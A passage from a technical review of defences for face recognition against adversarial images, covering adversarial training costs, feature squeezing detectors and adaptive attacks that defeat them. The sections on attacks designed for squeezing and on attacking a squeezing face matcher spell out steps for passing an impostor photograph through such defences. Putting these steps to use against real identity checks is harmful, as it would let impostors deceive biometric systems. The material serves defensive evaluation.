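| 3 | 39.5 | 50.7 | 34.6 | 35.3 | 33.2 |

Adversarial training added about 4 points for the smallest edits and 13.5 points, the largest gain, for edits that left volunteers recognising fewer than half of the pairs. It is debatable whether a network should match such images at all.

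Clean accuracy on LFW rose from 99.1% to 99.5%, but the test included only 216 LFW pairs, so the difference is one pair. A much larger test would be needed to show that the method does not reduce clean accuracy.

### What training costs in time

A seven-step attack needs seven forward and backward passes through the network before the pass that updates the parameters, so training takes about eight times as long as usual. Zhang and colleagues, who used ten steps, reported a typical slowdown of more than tenfold. Generating realistic edits is slower still. Training each *StyleAT* network took four days on eight graphics processors, after about nine processor-days of preparation that the developers could reuse.

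Adversarial training requires extra computation only during training, since the finished network is no larger and runs as fast as before. But a retrained network produces different embeddings, so the system's owner also has to recalculate every enrolled embedding from the original photographs. An owner who kept only the embeddings would have to ask people to enrol again.

### The loss of clean accuracy

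In 2026, robust object classifiers are still clearly less accurate on clean images than ordinary ones. *VanillaBench* (2026) compares published robust networks on CIFAR-10, with attacks limited to changes of 8 grey levels. The robust networks classify between 82% and 94% of clean images correctly, compared with 99.44% for the best ordinary network. Under a strong set of attacks, they classify between 27% and 64% correctly.

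Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, found that some of this loss is avoidable. They looked at training images that an attacker could push across a decision boundary with a tenth of the usual perturbation limit. Perturbing these images less during training improved clean accuracy and left robustness almost unchanged. Perturbing the other images less made the network much less robust.

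For faces, *RobFR* (2020), a benchmark of attacks and defences, also reports lower clean accuracy after adversarial training. Recent measurements on faces are scarce, and the *StyleAT* test is too small to be conclusive. The best recent evidence on embeddings comes from visual place recognition, in which a system identifies where a photograph was taken by finding the most similar embedding in a database of known places. The places in the tests are not in the training data, just as the people in face recognition tests are not.

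Kira, Rasheed and Mazzara (2026), in *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models*, attacked two current networks. With a budget of one grey level, the networks found the right place first for at most 0.2% of photographs. The researchers then fine-tuned both networks with a training budget of 4 levels. Plain adversarial training required a perturbed photograph to score higher with a picture of the same place than with pictures of other places. Their own version used a similar ranking loss and added an anchor:

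‖f_θ(x′) − f₀(x)‖²

Here f₀ is the original network, which is frozen, and f_θ is the network being trained. The anchor pulls f_θ's embedding of the perturbed photograph x′ towards f₀'s embedding of the clean photograph. A ranking loss alone allows any rearrangement of the embeddings that keeps the ranking right, including one that damages what the network learned earlier.

Kira and colleagues decided in advance to accept an accuracy loss of at most five percentage points on clean validation photographs. Plain adversarial training exceeded this limit at every stage they checked. With the anchor, the networks stayed within the limit and found the right place for 47.3% and 55.3% of photographs, averaged over attacks with budgets of 2 and 4 levels. Plain training eventually produced more robust networks, but only after they had lost about 13 to 14 points of clean accuracy.

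The clean loss was much larger on some test collections. The table shows the percentage of photographs for which one of the networks, SuperVLAD, ranked the right place first.

| Test collection | Clean, original network | Clean, anchored training | Attack, budget 2 | Attack, budget 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pitts30k | 92.3 | 90.7 | 76.4 | 50.1 |
| MSLS | 68.9 | 59.4 | 38.0 | 14.8 |
| Nordland | 85.7 | 68.7 | 24.7 | 3.7 |
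| SPED | 90.0 | 68.9 | 45.1 | 22.4 |

SPED and Nordland contain changes of season and light very unlike anything in the training photographs. Fine-tuning itself causes some of the loss, since a copy of the network given the same extra training on clean images lost 2.8 points on MSLS and 6.5 on Nordland.

Face networks could use the same anchor, since it needs no labels. The loss of accuracy on clean images may differ for faces, because a face fills an aligned crop and varies less than a street does between summer and winter. The test also used no match threshold, so it cannot show how false acceptances would change. The result still suggests that engineers should measure the accuracy loss on clean photographs from the cameras they will use.

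### Protection depends on the training attack

Resistance usually falls quickly once the attacker exceeds the training budget. Mądry and colleagues' network for recognizing handwritten digits lost accuracy sharply just beyond that budget. At twice the training budget, the anchored place-recognition networks identified the right place in 0% to 6.4% of photographs, depending on the collection. In Zhong and Deng's test, doubling the attack budget from 5 to 10 levels raised the success rate against one fine-tuned network from 5.7% to 49.5%.

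An engineer can train a network on a range of budgets instead of one. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) reports a network trained this way for CIFAR-10. It correctly classified 92.1% of clean images, 80.4% with an attack budget of 2 levels, 66.7% with 4 and 43.5% with 8. This approach reduces the trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness at the larger budgets but doesn't eliminate it.

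Training against one kind of change may not help against another. Removing the pixel perturbations from *StyleAT* training changed resistance to its own appearance edits by only about one point either way. DOA, which trains on patches, made a network up to 6 points worse against those edits. But it helped against DiffPrivate, another face-editing method, probably because DiffPrivate adds subtle pixel changes along with the visible ones. An attack that draws an entirely new face, like the one Kim and colleagues developed in 2025, is outside any pixel budget.

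### Is the loss tolerable at strict thresholds?

Adversarial training can reduce overall accuracy only slightly while sharply increasing false rejections at a strict threshold. Suppose impostor scores follow a bell curve centered at 0 and genuine scores follow one centered at 0.70, both with a standard deviation of 0.10. Suppose also that adversarial training lowers the average genuine score to 0.60 and changes nothing else.

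| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at the best threshold | 99.98% | 99.87% |
| Genuine pairs rejected at a false acceptance rate of 1 in 1,000 | 0.005% | 0.18% |
| Genuine pairs rejected at a false acceptance rate of 1 in 1 million | 1.2% | 10.6% |

The numbers are invented, but real score distributions behave similarly. A stricter threshold lies closer to the genuine scores, so the same shift pushes more of those scores below it.

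The LFW accuracies that Zhong and Deng report barely changed, but this offers little reassurance because they reflect performance at a lenient threshold. Even the stricter threshold in their attack test is based on only 3,000 impostor pairs, so a false acceptance rate of 0.1% means three pairs. To show with reasonable confidence that a system accepts fewer than one impostor in a million, an evaluator needs to test about 3 million independent impostor pairs and find no false matches.

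*StyleAT* uses an even more lenient threshold, a false acceptance rate of 1%. No one could call the loss tolerable for a phone or a border gate without knowing how many genuine pairs a network rejects at a false acceptance rate of one in a million.

How much accuracy a system's owner can accept losing also depends on what happens after a false rejection. A phone user can try again or type a passcode, but if a police search misses a wanted person, the error may go unnoticed.

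### Does the loss fall evenly?

Adversarial training could widen the large gaps in error rates that ordinary face networks already show between groups of people. *To be Robust or to be Fair* (2020) reports that adversarial training can cause serious differences between classes, both in accuracy on unaltered images and in robustness. Those classes are categories in a classification task, not demographic groups, so the result is a reason to check face networks for wider demographic gaps but does not show that adversarial training causes them.

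The place-recognition results support this too, because accuracy on unaltered photographs fell most when they were unlike the training data. If the same holds for faces, accuracy would fall most for people who are rare in the training photographs. Zhong and Deng report averages over whole collections, and most of the faces in LFW are white. An average can easily hide harm to a small group. If a group makes up 5% of the genuine pairs and its false rejection rate rises from 2% to 10%, the overall rate rises by only 0.4 percentage points.

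## Feature squeezing of face images

Feature squeezing reduces the detail in an image and, unlike adversarial training, leaves the network unchanged. Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, argued that images contain far more detail than a network needs, and that the surplus gives an attacker more ways to alter them. A pixel in an ordinary colour image can take about 16 million values. Cutting each of its three colours from 256 levels to 16 leaves 4,096 values, and people can hardly see the difference. Many slightly different images become identical, so the attacker has fewer distinct images to choose from.

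### Cleaning an image or detecting an attack

Engineers can use squeezing to clean images or to detect attacks. To clean an image, the system passes only a squeezed copy to the network, since squeezing may remove the perturbation. To detect an attack, the system runs both the original and the squeezed copy through the network and compares the outputs. The two outputs should be nearly the same for an ordinary photograph, but they often differ for an adversarial example because its effect depends on fine detail that squeezing disturbs. The system can then reject the suspect image or ask for another.

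Xu and colleagues recommend detecting adversarial images rather than relying on cleaning alone. If the system only cleans images, an attacker just needs one that fools the network after squeezing. With a detector, the image has to fool the network and give similar outputs before and after squeezing, which is harder.

Feature squeezing can clean images or detect attacks without retraining the network, and both uses also work with an adversarially trained network. Cleaning adds almost no computation, while a detector with three squeezers runs the network four times per image.

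### How the squeezers work

Bit-depth reduction rounds each colour value to a smaller set of levels. For a value x between 0 and 1 and a depth of b bits, the squeezed value is

round(x × (2^b − 1)) / (2^b − 1)

With 4 bits, 2^b − 1 is 15. A grey level of 100 out of 255 is 0.392. Multiplying by 15 gives 5.88, which rounds to 6, and dividing 6 by 15 gives 0.4, or grey level 102. All levels from 94 to 110 become 102.

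A median filter replaces each pixel value with the middle one of the values around it. Suppose that a patch of cheek contains one altered pixel:

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 118 | 121 | 120 |
| 122 | **240** | 119 |
| 121 | 117 | 120 |

The nine values in order are 117, 118, 119, 120, 120, 121, 121, 122 and 240. The fifth is 120, so the filter replaces 240 with 120 and the blemish disappears. A plain average would give 133 and leave a faint smudge. Median filters therefore work well against attacks that change a few pixels a lot, while bit-depth reduction hardly affects such attacks.

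For each small patch of an image, non-local smoothing searches a larger area for similar patches and replaces the original with their average. A filter described as 11-3-4 searches an area of 11 by 11 pixels for patches of 3 by 3 pixels, with a smoothing strength of 4. A cheek has many similar patches, so random noise there largely cancels out. The filter averages the edge of an eyelid mainly with other pieces of the same edge, so the edge stays sharp.

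### The detection score

Xu and colleagues designed the detector for classifiers, which give a probability for each class. They add up the absolute differences between the two lists of probabilities, a measure known as the L1 distance, and take the largest result over all squeezers:

score(x) = max over squeezers of ‖g(x) − g(squeeze(x))‖₁

Here g(x) is the list of probabilities for the image x. The score runs from 0, when the two lists are identical, to 2, when each list gives a probability of 1 to a different class. Suppose a classifier gives an image probabilities of 0.9 for "cat", 0.1 for "dog" and 0 for "horse", and gives the squeezed copy 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. The differences are 0.7, 0.6 and 0.1, so the score is 1.4.

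Taking the maximum score lets one detector cover several kinds of attack, since an attack that survives rounding may not survive a median filter. The harshest squeezer, however, determines how high clean images score. The researchers set the alarm threshold using only clean images, with no examples of attacks, at a score that no more than 5% of those images exceeded.

### Detection rates on digits and objects

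Xu and colleagues ran these tests on handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs of objects (CIFAR-10) and larger photographs (ImageNet), not on faces. They used up to eleven attacks on each collection. The table gives percentages for the best combination of squeezers on each. The last column covers the basic iterative method, which repeats the fast gradient sign method in small steps and closely resembles projected gradient descent.

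| Collection | Squeezers | False alarms | Detected, all attacks | Detected, fast gradient sign | Detected, basic iterative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1-bit, 2×2 median | 4.0 | 98.2 | 100 | 97.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5-bit, 2×2 median, non-local | 4.9 | 84.5 | 20.8 | 55.0 |
| ImageNet | 5-bit, 2×2 median, non-local | 8.3 | 85.9 | 43.4 | 64.4 |

The detector missed most of the fast gradient sign attacks on the two photograph collections. Each of these figures comes from only about 50 images, but the gap from the averages is too large to be due to chance. The averages are high because most of the attacks look for the smallest change that fools the network. Six of the eleven were versions of one such method, the Carlini–Wagner attack, and the detector caught at least 98% of each version on CIFAR-10. In a companion note, *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples*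 (2017), the same researchers suggest that keeping the change so small makes the attack easy to undo. The methods most often used against face matchers instead make the largest change their preset limit allows, so the last two columns are a better guide to how the detector would perform on faces.

Xu and colleagues suspect that the detector missed these attacks because they make larger changes. Their measurements support this for the fast gradient sign method but not for the basic iterative method. On CIFAR-10, the basic iterative method changed images less than the L-infinity version of the Carlini–Wagner attack did, by both the L-infinity and L2 norms, yet the detector caught only 55% of its images, compared with at least 98% of the Carlini–Wagner images.

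Cleaning the images gave similarly weak results. Basic iterative attacks on ImageNet changed each pixel value by only about one grey level and reduced the classifier's accuracy to 0%. Reducing the images to 4 bits raised accuracy to 4%, and a 3×3 median filter raised it to 41%. The filter also reduced accuracy on clean images from 69.7% to 62.1%.

The attackers in these tests did not know about the squeezing, and *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) reports that an attacker who knows about it can evade the detector.

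### Cleaning faces in the Turku test

Mahmoudifar tried four squeezers on the 400 face pairs from the Turku test, using them only to clean the images. Each squeezer processed both photographs in a pair after the attack. The network and the threshold stayed the same, and the attacker did not account for the squeezing.

The first three columns of figures in the table give the percentage of correct decisions, with attacks at the largest budget, 0.010. The last column gives an estimate of the budget at which projected gradient descent would do about as much damage to the undefended system.

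| Defence | Clean | Fast gradient sign | Projected gradient descent | Equivalent budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 44.3 | 34.0 | 0.010 |
| JPEG compression, quality 50 | 99.5 | 66.5 | 59.3 | 0.006 |
| Gaussian blur, radius 1 | 99.0 | 64.5 | 55.5 | 0.006 |
| 3×3 median filter | 99.8 | 59.3 | 50.8 | 0.007 |
| 4-bit colour | 99.0 | 58.3 | 51.8 | 0.007 |

JPEG compression did best, raising accuracy under projected gradient descent from 34% to 59%. Without a defence, the system scored 58.5% at a budget of 0.006, so compression helped about as much as cutting the attacker's budget by 40%. The equivalent budgets are nearly the same for the fast gradient sign method. An attacker could offset this loss with a somewhat larger change, still under three grey levels.

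The median filter did slightly worse than 4-bit colour under projected gradient descent, although Mahmoudifar describes 4-bit colour as the weakest of the four methods. The difference is four pairs out of 400, too few to rank the two methods. Even JPEG's lead over blur is only 15 pairs.

The figures for clean images start at 100% because the test included only pairs that the system had already judged correctly. Squeezing could therefore only add errors, and it added between one and four. With so few errors and such a lenient threshold, the test gives little indication of how many errors squeezing would add on a phone or at a border gate.

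JPEG and blur probably work because they remove fine patterns. JPEG compression divides an image into small blocks, describes each block as a mixture of smooth and fine patterns, and stores the fine ones less precisely. A perturbation that alternates between neighbouring pixels therefore loses much of its strength, while the broad shading of a face survives. Guo, Zhou and colleagues (2024) also report in *Improving the JPEG-resistance of Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition by Interpolation Smoothing* that JPEG compression can greatly weaken adversarial face images, which they attribute to the loss of fine patterns.

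The same reasoning may explain why blur did better than the median filter. Blurring averages the perturbations of neighbouring pixels, which partly cancel if some are positive and others negative. A 3×3 median filter outputs the value of one of its nine input pixels, with that pixel's perturbation intact.

If each pixel's perturbation went up or down independently of its neighbours, a blur of this strength would leave about a sixth of the attack's effect. The equivalent budget implies that more than half remained, so the attack probably often changed neighbouring pixels in the same direction.

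Squeezers this mild would do little against patterns that people wear. In a crop 160 pixels wide, the narrowest stripe that Borsukiewicz and colleagues allowed in their face paint would be about 10 pixels wide. Across most of that stripe, all nine pixels in a 3×3 window are paint, so the median filter leaves it in place.

### Why 4-bit colour helps little

Rounding to 4-bit colour, whose 16 levels lie 17 grey levels apart, erases a change of 1.3 grey levels for most pixel values. But the few values that cross a rounding boundary shift by a full 17 grey levels, so the average change stays about the same.

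Suppose the original values are spread evenly between the levels, and the attacker raises one by 1.275, the exact equivalent of a budget of 0.010. The value crosses a boundary only if it was less than 1.275 below it. The chance of that is

1.275 / 17 = 0.075

so 92.5% of the values round to the same level as before. The other 7.5% jump by a whole level, or 17. The average shift is 0.075 × 17 = 1.275, exactly as large as before rounding.

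The match score depends on the sum of many small effects, so the average change matters more than the number of values changed. In the earlier example with 76,800 values and an average gradient of 0.0005, the attack shifted the score by 0.384. After rounding, about 5,760 values would jump by 17 levels each, which is 0.133 on the network's scale from −1 to 1. Their combined effect is 5,760 × 0.133 × 0.0005, or 0.384 again. The values that jump are random, but there are so many that the randomness has little effect on the total.

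Using fewer bits doesn't change this result. If the levels lie d apart and the attacker shifts each value by e, a fraction e/d of the values jump by d, so the average change is still e.

Rounding works much better on MNIST because the digits are almost entirely black or white. When pixel values between 0 and 1 are rounded to two levels, the boundary is at 0.5. A perturbation of 0.30 cannot push a value of 0.1 or 0.9 across that boundary, so rounding removes it. Skin is smoothly shaded, with pixel values at every distance from a boundary, so results on digits are a poor guide to results on faces.

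The calculation doesn't explain why 4-bit colour raised accuracy under projected gradient descent from 34% to 52% in Turku. A likely reason is that rounding also changes the clean image, by up to 8.5 levels per value and typically by about 5, nearly four times the attacker's change. The network's gradients are somewhat different for the rounded image, so some of the attacker's changes no longer push the score in the intended direction. Rounding would then protect the system because the attacker didn't know about it, rather than because it removed the perturbation.

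### A detector for a face matcher

A face matcher has no class probabilities to compare. It can compare embeddings instead, by treating the photograph and its squeezed copy as a pair:

d(x) = max over squeezers of [1 − s(x, squeeze(x))]

Alternatively, it can check how much squeezing changes the match score with an enrolled photograph y:

m(x, y) = max over squeezers of |s(x, y) − s(squeeze(x), y)|

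Comparing embeddings suits identification, because the system can check a photograph once, before it searches the enrolled faces. For verification, it makes sense to compare match scores, which leaves out changes in the embedding that have no effect on the decision. Since m cannot exceed √(2d), a photograph that scores at least 0.98 against each of its squeezed copies has a d of at most 0.02, and squeezing cannot change its match score with anyone by more than 0.20.

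The owner would set the alarm threshold in four steps:

1. Collect clean photographs from the cameras that the system will use, including dark and blurred ones.
2. Calculate d or m for each photograph.
3. Choose the value that only a tolerable share of them exceeds, such as 1%.
4. Check the false alarm rate on other clean photographs.

The fourth step matters because a threshold can produce more false alarms on new images than on the images used to set it. Xu and colleagues aimed for at most 5% false alarms on ImageNet and got 8.3% on images they had not used to set the threshold. In the companion note, they tested a detector on a CIFAR-10 classifier that labeled only 78.3% of clean images correctly, and the detector raised false alarms for 20.3% of clean images. They attribute this to the classifier's unstable outputs. A face network may be just as unstable on blurred or badly lit faces,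 which would raise the false alarm rate for poor photographs.

A false alarm rate of 5% would stop 500 of every 10,000 honest travellers at a border gate. That may be acceptable if the gate only takes another photograph, but not if an officer has to question each person. Lowering the rate also reduces detection. On CIFAR-10, Xu and colleagues found that cutting false alarms from 4.9% to 1.3% lowered detection from 84.5% to 61.9%.

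The Turku figures give a rough idea of how the match-score version would perform. If JPEG compression reduces the effective budget from 0.010 to 0.006, the same average gradient as before implies that it should move an attacked impostor's score back by about 0.15. On clean pairs, compression changed the average genuine and impostor scores by only about 0.004 each. The gap looks promising, but increases and decreases for individual pairs cancel out in an average. The false alarm rate depends on the clean pairs that change most, and Mahmoudifar did not test detection.

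Published tests on faces seem to use squeezing only to clean images. In a large review, *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models*, Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues (2021) compared eight detectors on images of digits, house numbers and objects, but not faces. Face researchers have more often trained a separate network to recognise adversarial images. Sayed, Kilany and colleagues (2023), in *VeriFace*, report that such a network detected attacks on LFW photographs with 100% accuracy. *FaceGuard* (2020) reports that SmartBox, an earlier trained detector, correctly classified only 57% of LFW images across six attacks, while guessing would be correct about half the time on a balanced test.

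A trained detector can fail on attacks unlike those in its training data, so a perfect result on a few known attacks is weak evidence that it will catch new ones. A squeezing detector avoids this problem because its threshold depends only on clean photographs, but it can still miss any attack whose effect remains after squeezing.

### Squeezing and learned denoising

A squeezer applies a fixed rule that needs no training. A learned denoiser is a network trained to turn damaged images into clean ones. It can learn what faces look like and restore detail that a blur would destroy, but it depends on its training data and takes more computation.

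In *VeriFace*, Sayed and colleagues used bit-depth reduction and other fixed transformations to clean LFW photographs, and also trained a network to remove perturbations. With this network, dodging attacks succeeded in 6.5% of cases, far less often than with the other methods they tried. However, they trained the network on 3,000 genuine and 3,000 impostor pairs from LFW and tested it on 3,000 genuine LFW pairs. These appear to be the same genuine pairs, in which case the result would overstate how well the network handles new faces.

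Xu and colleagues suggested that eigenfaces might make a good squeezer for face recognition. Eigenfaces are typical patterns, calculated from many clean photographs, that can be combined into an approximate copy of any face. *Perturbation Inactivation Based Adversarial Defense for Face Recognition* (2022) tested this idea and found that a fixed set of patterns removed perturbations but also some useful information. The paper therefore introduced a network that chooses which of 2,500 patterns to keep for each photograph. The network was trained on images damaged by random noise instead of attacks, and the training rewarded accurate copies that used few patterns.

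They compared their method with others on ArcFace, using LFW pairs and perturbations whose overall size was 4% of the image's. The table gives equal error rates in percent when the attacker did not know of the defence. A rate near 100% means almost all attacked genuine pairs scored lower than attacked impostor pairs. Total variation minimisation uses a fixed rule to find a smoother image close to the original. Quilting rebuilds the image from small pieces of clean images, and MagNet is a learned denoiser.

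| Defence | Clean | Fast gradient sign | Projected gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.44 | 42.0 | 99.7 |
| Total variation minimisation | 2.95 | 19.9 | 96.6 |
| Quilting | 8.77 | 9.0 | 45.8 |
| MagNet | 1.52 | 7.8 | 46.1 |
| Learned choice of patterns | 1.95 | 6.2 | 29.8 |

The comparison did not include bit-depth reduction or a median filter. Total variation minimisation, the tested method most similar to the smoothing squeezers, barely helped against projected gradient descent. The learned choice of patterns worked best against both attacks, but an equal error rate of 30% would still make a matcher useless.

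Squeezing sometimes detects more attacks than learned denoising. Xu and colleagues compared their squeezing detector with MagNet, which uses learned denoising, at equal false alarm rates. MagNet caught 95.6% of the successful attacks on digits, while squeezing caught 78.8%. On CIFAR-10, squeezing caught 61.9% and MagNet 50.5%.

The ArcFace results also show the accuracy lost to cleaning more clearly than the Turku test does, because the undefended system made very few errors on clean pairs. Every defence in the table at least tripled the clean error rate. Training the matcher on cleaned images might recover some of the lost accuracy. Kilany and Mahfouz describe ImageNet tests in which image transformations worked particularly well after the network had trained on transformed images. But retraining a face network would use up much of the computation that squeezing saves. A detector avoids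 the loss of matching accuracy because the system still matches the original photograph, but it can raise false alarms on honest users.

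## Defences against an attacker who knows them

Feature squeezing may fool an attacker who does not expect it, but the system's owner would have to keep it secret for as long as the system runs. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) therefore say in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that any proposal for a defence must include an attempt at an adaptive attack, which is an attack designed with knowledge of the defence.

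### The argument for squeezing, step by step

Xu and colleagues expect squeezing to work because it shrinks the space an attacker can search. Their argument has three steps:

1. Squeezing turns many different images into one, so fewer distinct images can reach the network.
2. With fewer images in total, there are fewer harmful ones.
3. With fewer harmful images, an attacker has more trouble finding one.

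Squeezing turns many different images into the same one. If an attacker can move each value in a 160-by-160-pixel colour crop up or down by one grey level, the number of possible images has more than 36,000 digits. After rounding to 4-bit colour, only the roughly 9,000 values next to a rounding boundary can still change, and the number of distinct results has about 2,700 digits.

Squeezing probably reduces the number of harmful images too, but the attacker needs only one, and the number of possible images still has 2,700 digits. Squeezing can also make a change more harmful. Xu and colleagues describe an image whose pixels are all either 0.49 or 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1. A person sees plain grey, but rounding to black and white produces whatever picture the attacker chose. They add that their detector would easily catch this trick, so it threatens only systems that use squeezing to clean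 images.

The last step is the weakest. For an attacker who follows gradients, the difficulty depends on whether they can find a useful direction and how far they have to go, rather than on scarcity, which would matter if they tried images at random.

### Attacks designed for squeezing

Warren He and colleagues measured that distance in *Adversarial Example Defenses*. They drew 100 random test images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and attacked those that the classifier had labelled correctly. Their attack looked for the smallest change that produced a wrong answer, and they adapted it to each defence:

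- **Colour reduction.** They ran the attack on the network without the squeezer, but after every step they checked whether the squeezed image also fooled the network. They restarted from many random points and kept the smallest successful change.
- **Median filter.** They included the filter in the gradient calculation.
- **Combined detector.** They followed the gradients for the original and the smoothed copy together. They accepted an image only if it fooled the classifier and its detection score, which included the colour-reduced copy, stayed below the alarm threshold.

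The attacks succeeded on every image against every defence in the table. The only exception in the study was 2-bit colour on digits, where 99% of attacks succeeded. The table gives the average L2 size of the change to each image, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

| Defence | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.38 | 0.214 |
| Colour reduction (1-bit on MNIST, 3-bit on CIFAR-10) | 3.86 | 0.945 |
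| 2×2 median filter | 1.57 | 0.205 |
| Both squeezers, as a detector | 4.76 | 0.601 |

On CIFAR-10, colour reduction forced the attacker to make a change more than four times as large. Spread evenly over the image, this larger change is still only about 4 grey levels per value, up from 1, and He and colleagues describe it as imperceptible. Milder rounding made almost no difference. On digits, 4-bit colour raised the average change from 1.38 to 1.39.

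The median filter did not make the attack harder on CIFAR-10, and a 5×5 filter on digits made it easier, with an average change of 0.612. A filter this wide probably erases much of a thin pen stroke, so the digit is already hard to classify before the attack. The filter reduces the number of possible images but weakens the system, although the argument from a smaller search space predicts that it should strengthen it.

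Oddly, beating the combined detector on CIFAR-10 took a smaller change to the image than beating colour reduction alone. This is probably because the attack on colour reduction relied partly on luck, so 0.945 overstates the change an attacker needs. The images that beat the detector had an average detection score of 0.168, compared with 0.225 for clean images, so by this measure they were less suspicious than clean images.

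### The reply from Xu and colleagues

Xu and colleagues reran the attack on their own digit classifier, with a detection threshold of 0.0029 instead of 0.3076. The attack succeeded on 68% of images when any wrong answer counted, and on 44% or 24% when it had to produce a particular wrong answer. They also objected that the attacker could change pixels without limit, which left many digits unrecognisable or obviously suspicious. When they cut every change back to at most 0.3, the success rate fell to 1% or less.

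Their argument is reasonable for digits, where the largest change to a pixel averaged about 0.8 or more. But trimming a finished attack is a poor test of what an attacker could do within a limit of 0.3. The original attack spread its changes with large ones allowed, whereas an attacker who knew the limit would plan for it from the start.

The strict alarm threshold also depends on the digits being almost black and white, so that squeezing barely changes the classifier's output. For photographs, Xu and colleagues had to set the threshold at 1.14 for CIFAR-10 and 1.21 for ImageNet, on a scale that ends at 2. With these thresholds, squeezing can change the output for an attacker's image far more before the alarm goes off. Face photographs are probably more like the images in these two datasets than like digits.

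*Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength* (2018) reports that attackers may not need to adapt. On both MNIST and CIFAR-10, two existing attacks got past the combined detector when run at higher strength, with little visible distortion in the images. This agrees with the detector's poor results on attacks that use their whole budget.

Xu and colleagues also suggested making the squeezer unpredictable. When they varied the cutoff between black and white at random, the attack's success rate on images of digits fell from 68% to 17%. An attacker who prepared for three cutoffs at once raised it to 46.5%, but with larger and more suspicious changes to the images.

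Sharad, Truong and colleagues (2020), in *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples*, tested the idea on 100 ImageNet photographs by adding random noise to every pixel before squeezing. Attackers who knew the defence fully still succeeded, but they took longer. Without the noise, they needed fewer than 20 steps to give their chosen label a probability of 0.8. With the stronger noise, they needed about 140 steps to reach 0.6. That delay may matter if an attacker has to work in real time, but someone preparing a passport photograph at home can wait. Noise at half the stronger level also lowered accuracy on clean photographs from 68% to 61% with 4-bit colour.

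### How rounding hides the gradient

Rounding disrupts the gradient calculation that attackers rely on. In 4-bit colour, pixel values from 106 to 110 all become 102, while 111 becomes 119. Most tiny changes therefore have no effect on the squeezed image, so the gradient is zero and the attacker can't use it to work out how to change each pixel. The face matcher still has the same weakness, but it is harder to find.

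Athalye and colleagues call this a shattered gradient, one of several kinds of obfuscated gradient. Their remedy is to use the real squeezer when running the image through the system, and to pretend that it does nothing when working backwards. For a face matcher, this means

∇ₓ s(q(x), y) ≈ ∇_z s(z, y), calculated at z = q(x)

where q is the squeezer, x is the attacker's photograph, y is the enrolled one and s is the match score. The attack repeats four steps:

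1. Squeeze the current photograph and run the squeezed copy through the network.
2. Find the gradient of the match score for each value in the squeezed copy.
3. Move each value in the unsqueezed photograph in the direction that this gradient indicates.
4. Bring any value that has left the perturbation budget back inside it.

If the gradient at the squeezed value of 102 shows that brightening the pixel would help the attack, the attacker raises the original value from 106 to 107, then to 108, and so on. The score does not change until the value reaches 111, but the attacker already knows which way to move it. The approximation works because a squeezed photograph looks much like the original, so the network's gradients are similar for both.

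Athalye and colleagues used this method against five image transformations, including colour reduction and JPEG compression, that had done well in the ImageNet tests Kilany and Mahfouz describe. Where a defence made random choices, they averaged over those choices. Accuracy fell to 0% for the strongest of the five, and every attack produced the label the attacker had chosen. They also examined nine defences from a leading 2018 conference. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the new attacks defeated six of those completely and one partly.

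JPEG compression did best in Turku against an attacker who didn't know about the defence, but it can fail against one who does. *Feature Distillation* (2018) reports 0% accuracy on ImageNet under the adaptive attack at a JPEG quality of 75. Lowering the quality to 10 raised this to 45%, but reduced accuracy on clean images from 78% to 61%. The paper's own version of JPEG did better in a test with 100 attack steps, but its accuracy was only 2% in *Countering Adversarial Examples* (2021), which used 1,000 steps.

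### Attacking a face matcher that squeezes

The same method should carry over to a detector that compares match scores before and after squeezing. An impostor has to make the photograph and all its squeezed copies match the victim, so they would raise the average

[s(x, y) + s(q₁(x), y) + … + s(qₖ(x), y)] / (k + 1)

for k squeezers. If all these scores end up high and close together, the system accepts the photograph and the detector has nothing to report. The calculation is much like attacking several surrogate networks at once. If the detector compares embeddings instead, the attacker can add the similarity between the photograph and each squeezed copy to the sum. Only an experiment could tell how much larger the changes would have to be on faces.

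Parlayıcı and colleagues ran a comparable experiment with alignment. Attacks that ignored alignment lost much of their effect, but recovered once the gradient calculation included it. Blurring and JPEG compression also process the image before the matcher does, so attackers could probably make up much of the loss there too.

Learned denoisers face the same problem. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) describes them as particularly susceptible to adaptive attacks that calculate gradients accurately. However, an attack tailored to a defence may fail when that defence is absent. *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification* (2026) describes an adaptive attack on a voice recognition system with a denoiser. When the researchers removed the denoiser that held up best among the paper's own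 versions, the attack recordings stopped working. A photograph tailored to one squeezer may likewise fail against a system that uses a different one or none.

### Why adversarial training does not rely on hidden gradients

An adversarially trained network still has useful gradients, which training uses at every step to create the perturbed images. An attacker can find the best direction in which to change an image as easily as before, but training has reduced how much each step in that direction changes the network's output.

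Athalye and colleagues list five signs of hidden gradients:

- One-step attacks work better than multi-step ones.
- Black-box attacks work better than white-box ones.
- Attacks fail on some images even without a limit on the change.
- Random guessing finds harmful images that gradient attacks miss.
- A larger budget does not make attacks more successful.

They could not lower the robustness that Mądry and colleagues reported for their adversarially trained networks, and they note that Mądry's group had already tested for all five. The CIFAR-10 network kept 47% accuracy against changes of 8 grey levels, while rounding defences fell to zero. Zhong and Deng's face networks pass at least the test of allowing larger changes, since doubling the allowed change made attacks far more successful.

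However, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that some defences hide gradients without showing the five signs on the list. They studied defences that add random noise inside the network, but their warning applies to any test that relies on the list alone.

### Do the two defences add up?

Xu and colleagues tested adversarial training combined with feature squeezing on all 10,000 MNIST test digits. Their adversarially trained network had learned from projected gradient descent attacks with a budget of 0.3, and their squeezer rounded each pixel to black or white. With an attack budget of 0.4, accuracy was 87.60% with squeezing alone, 14.84% with adversarial training alone and 94.21% with both.

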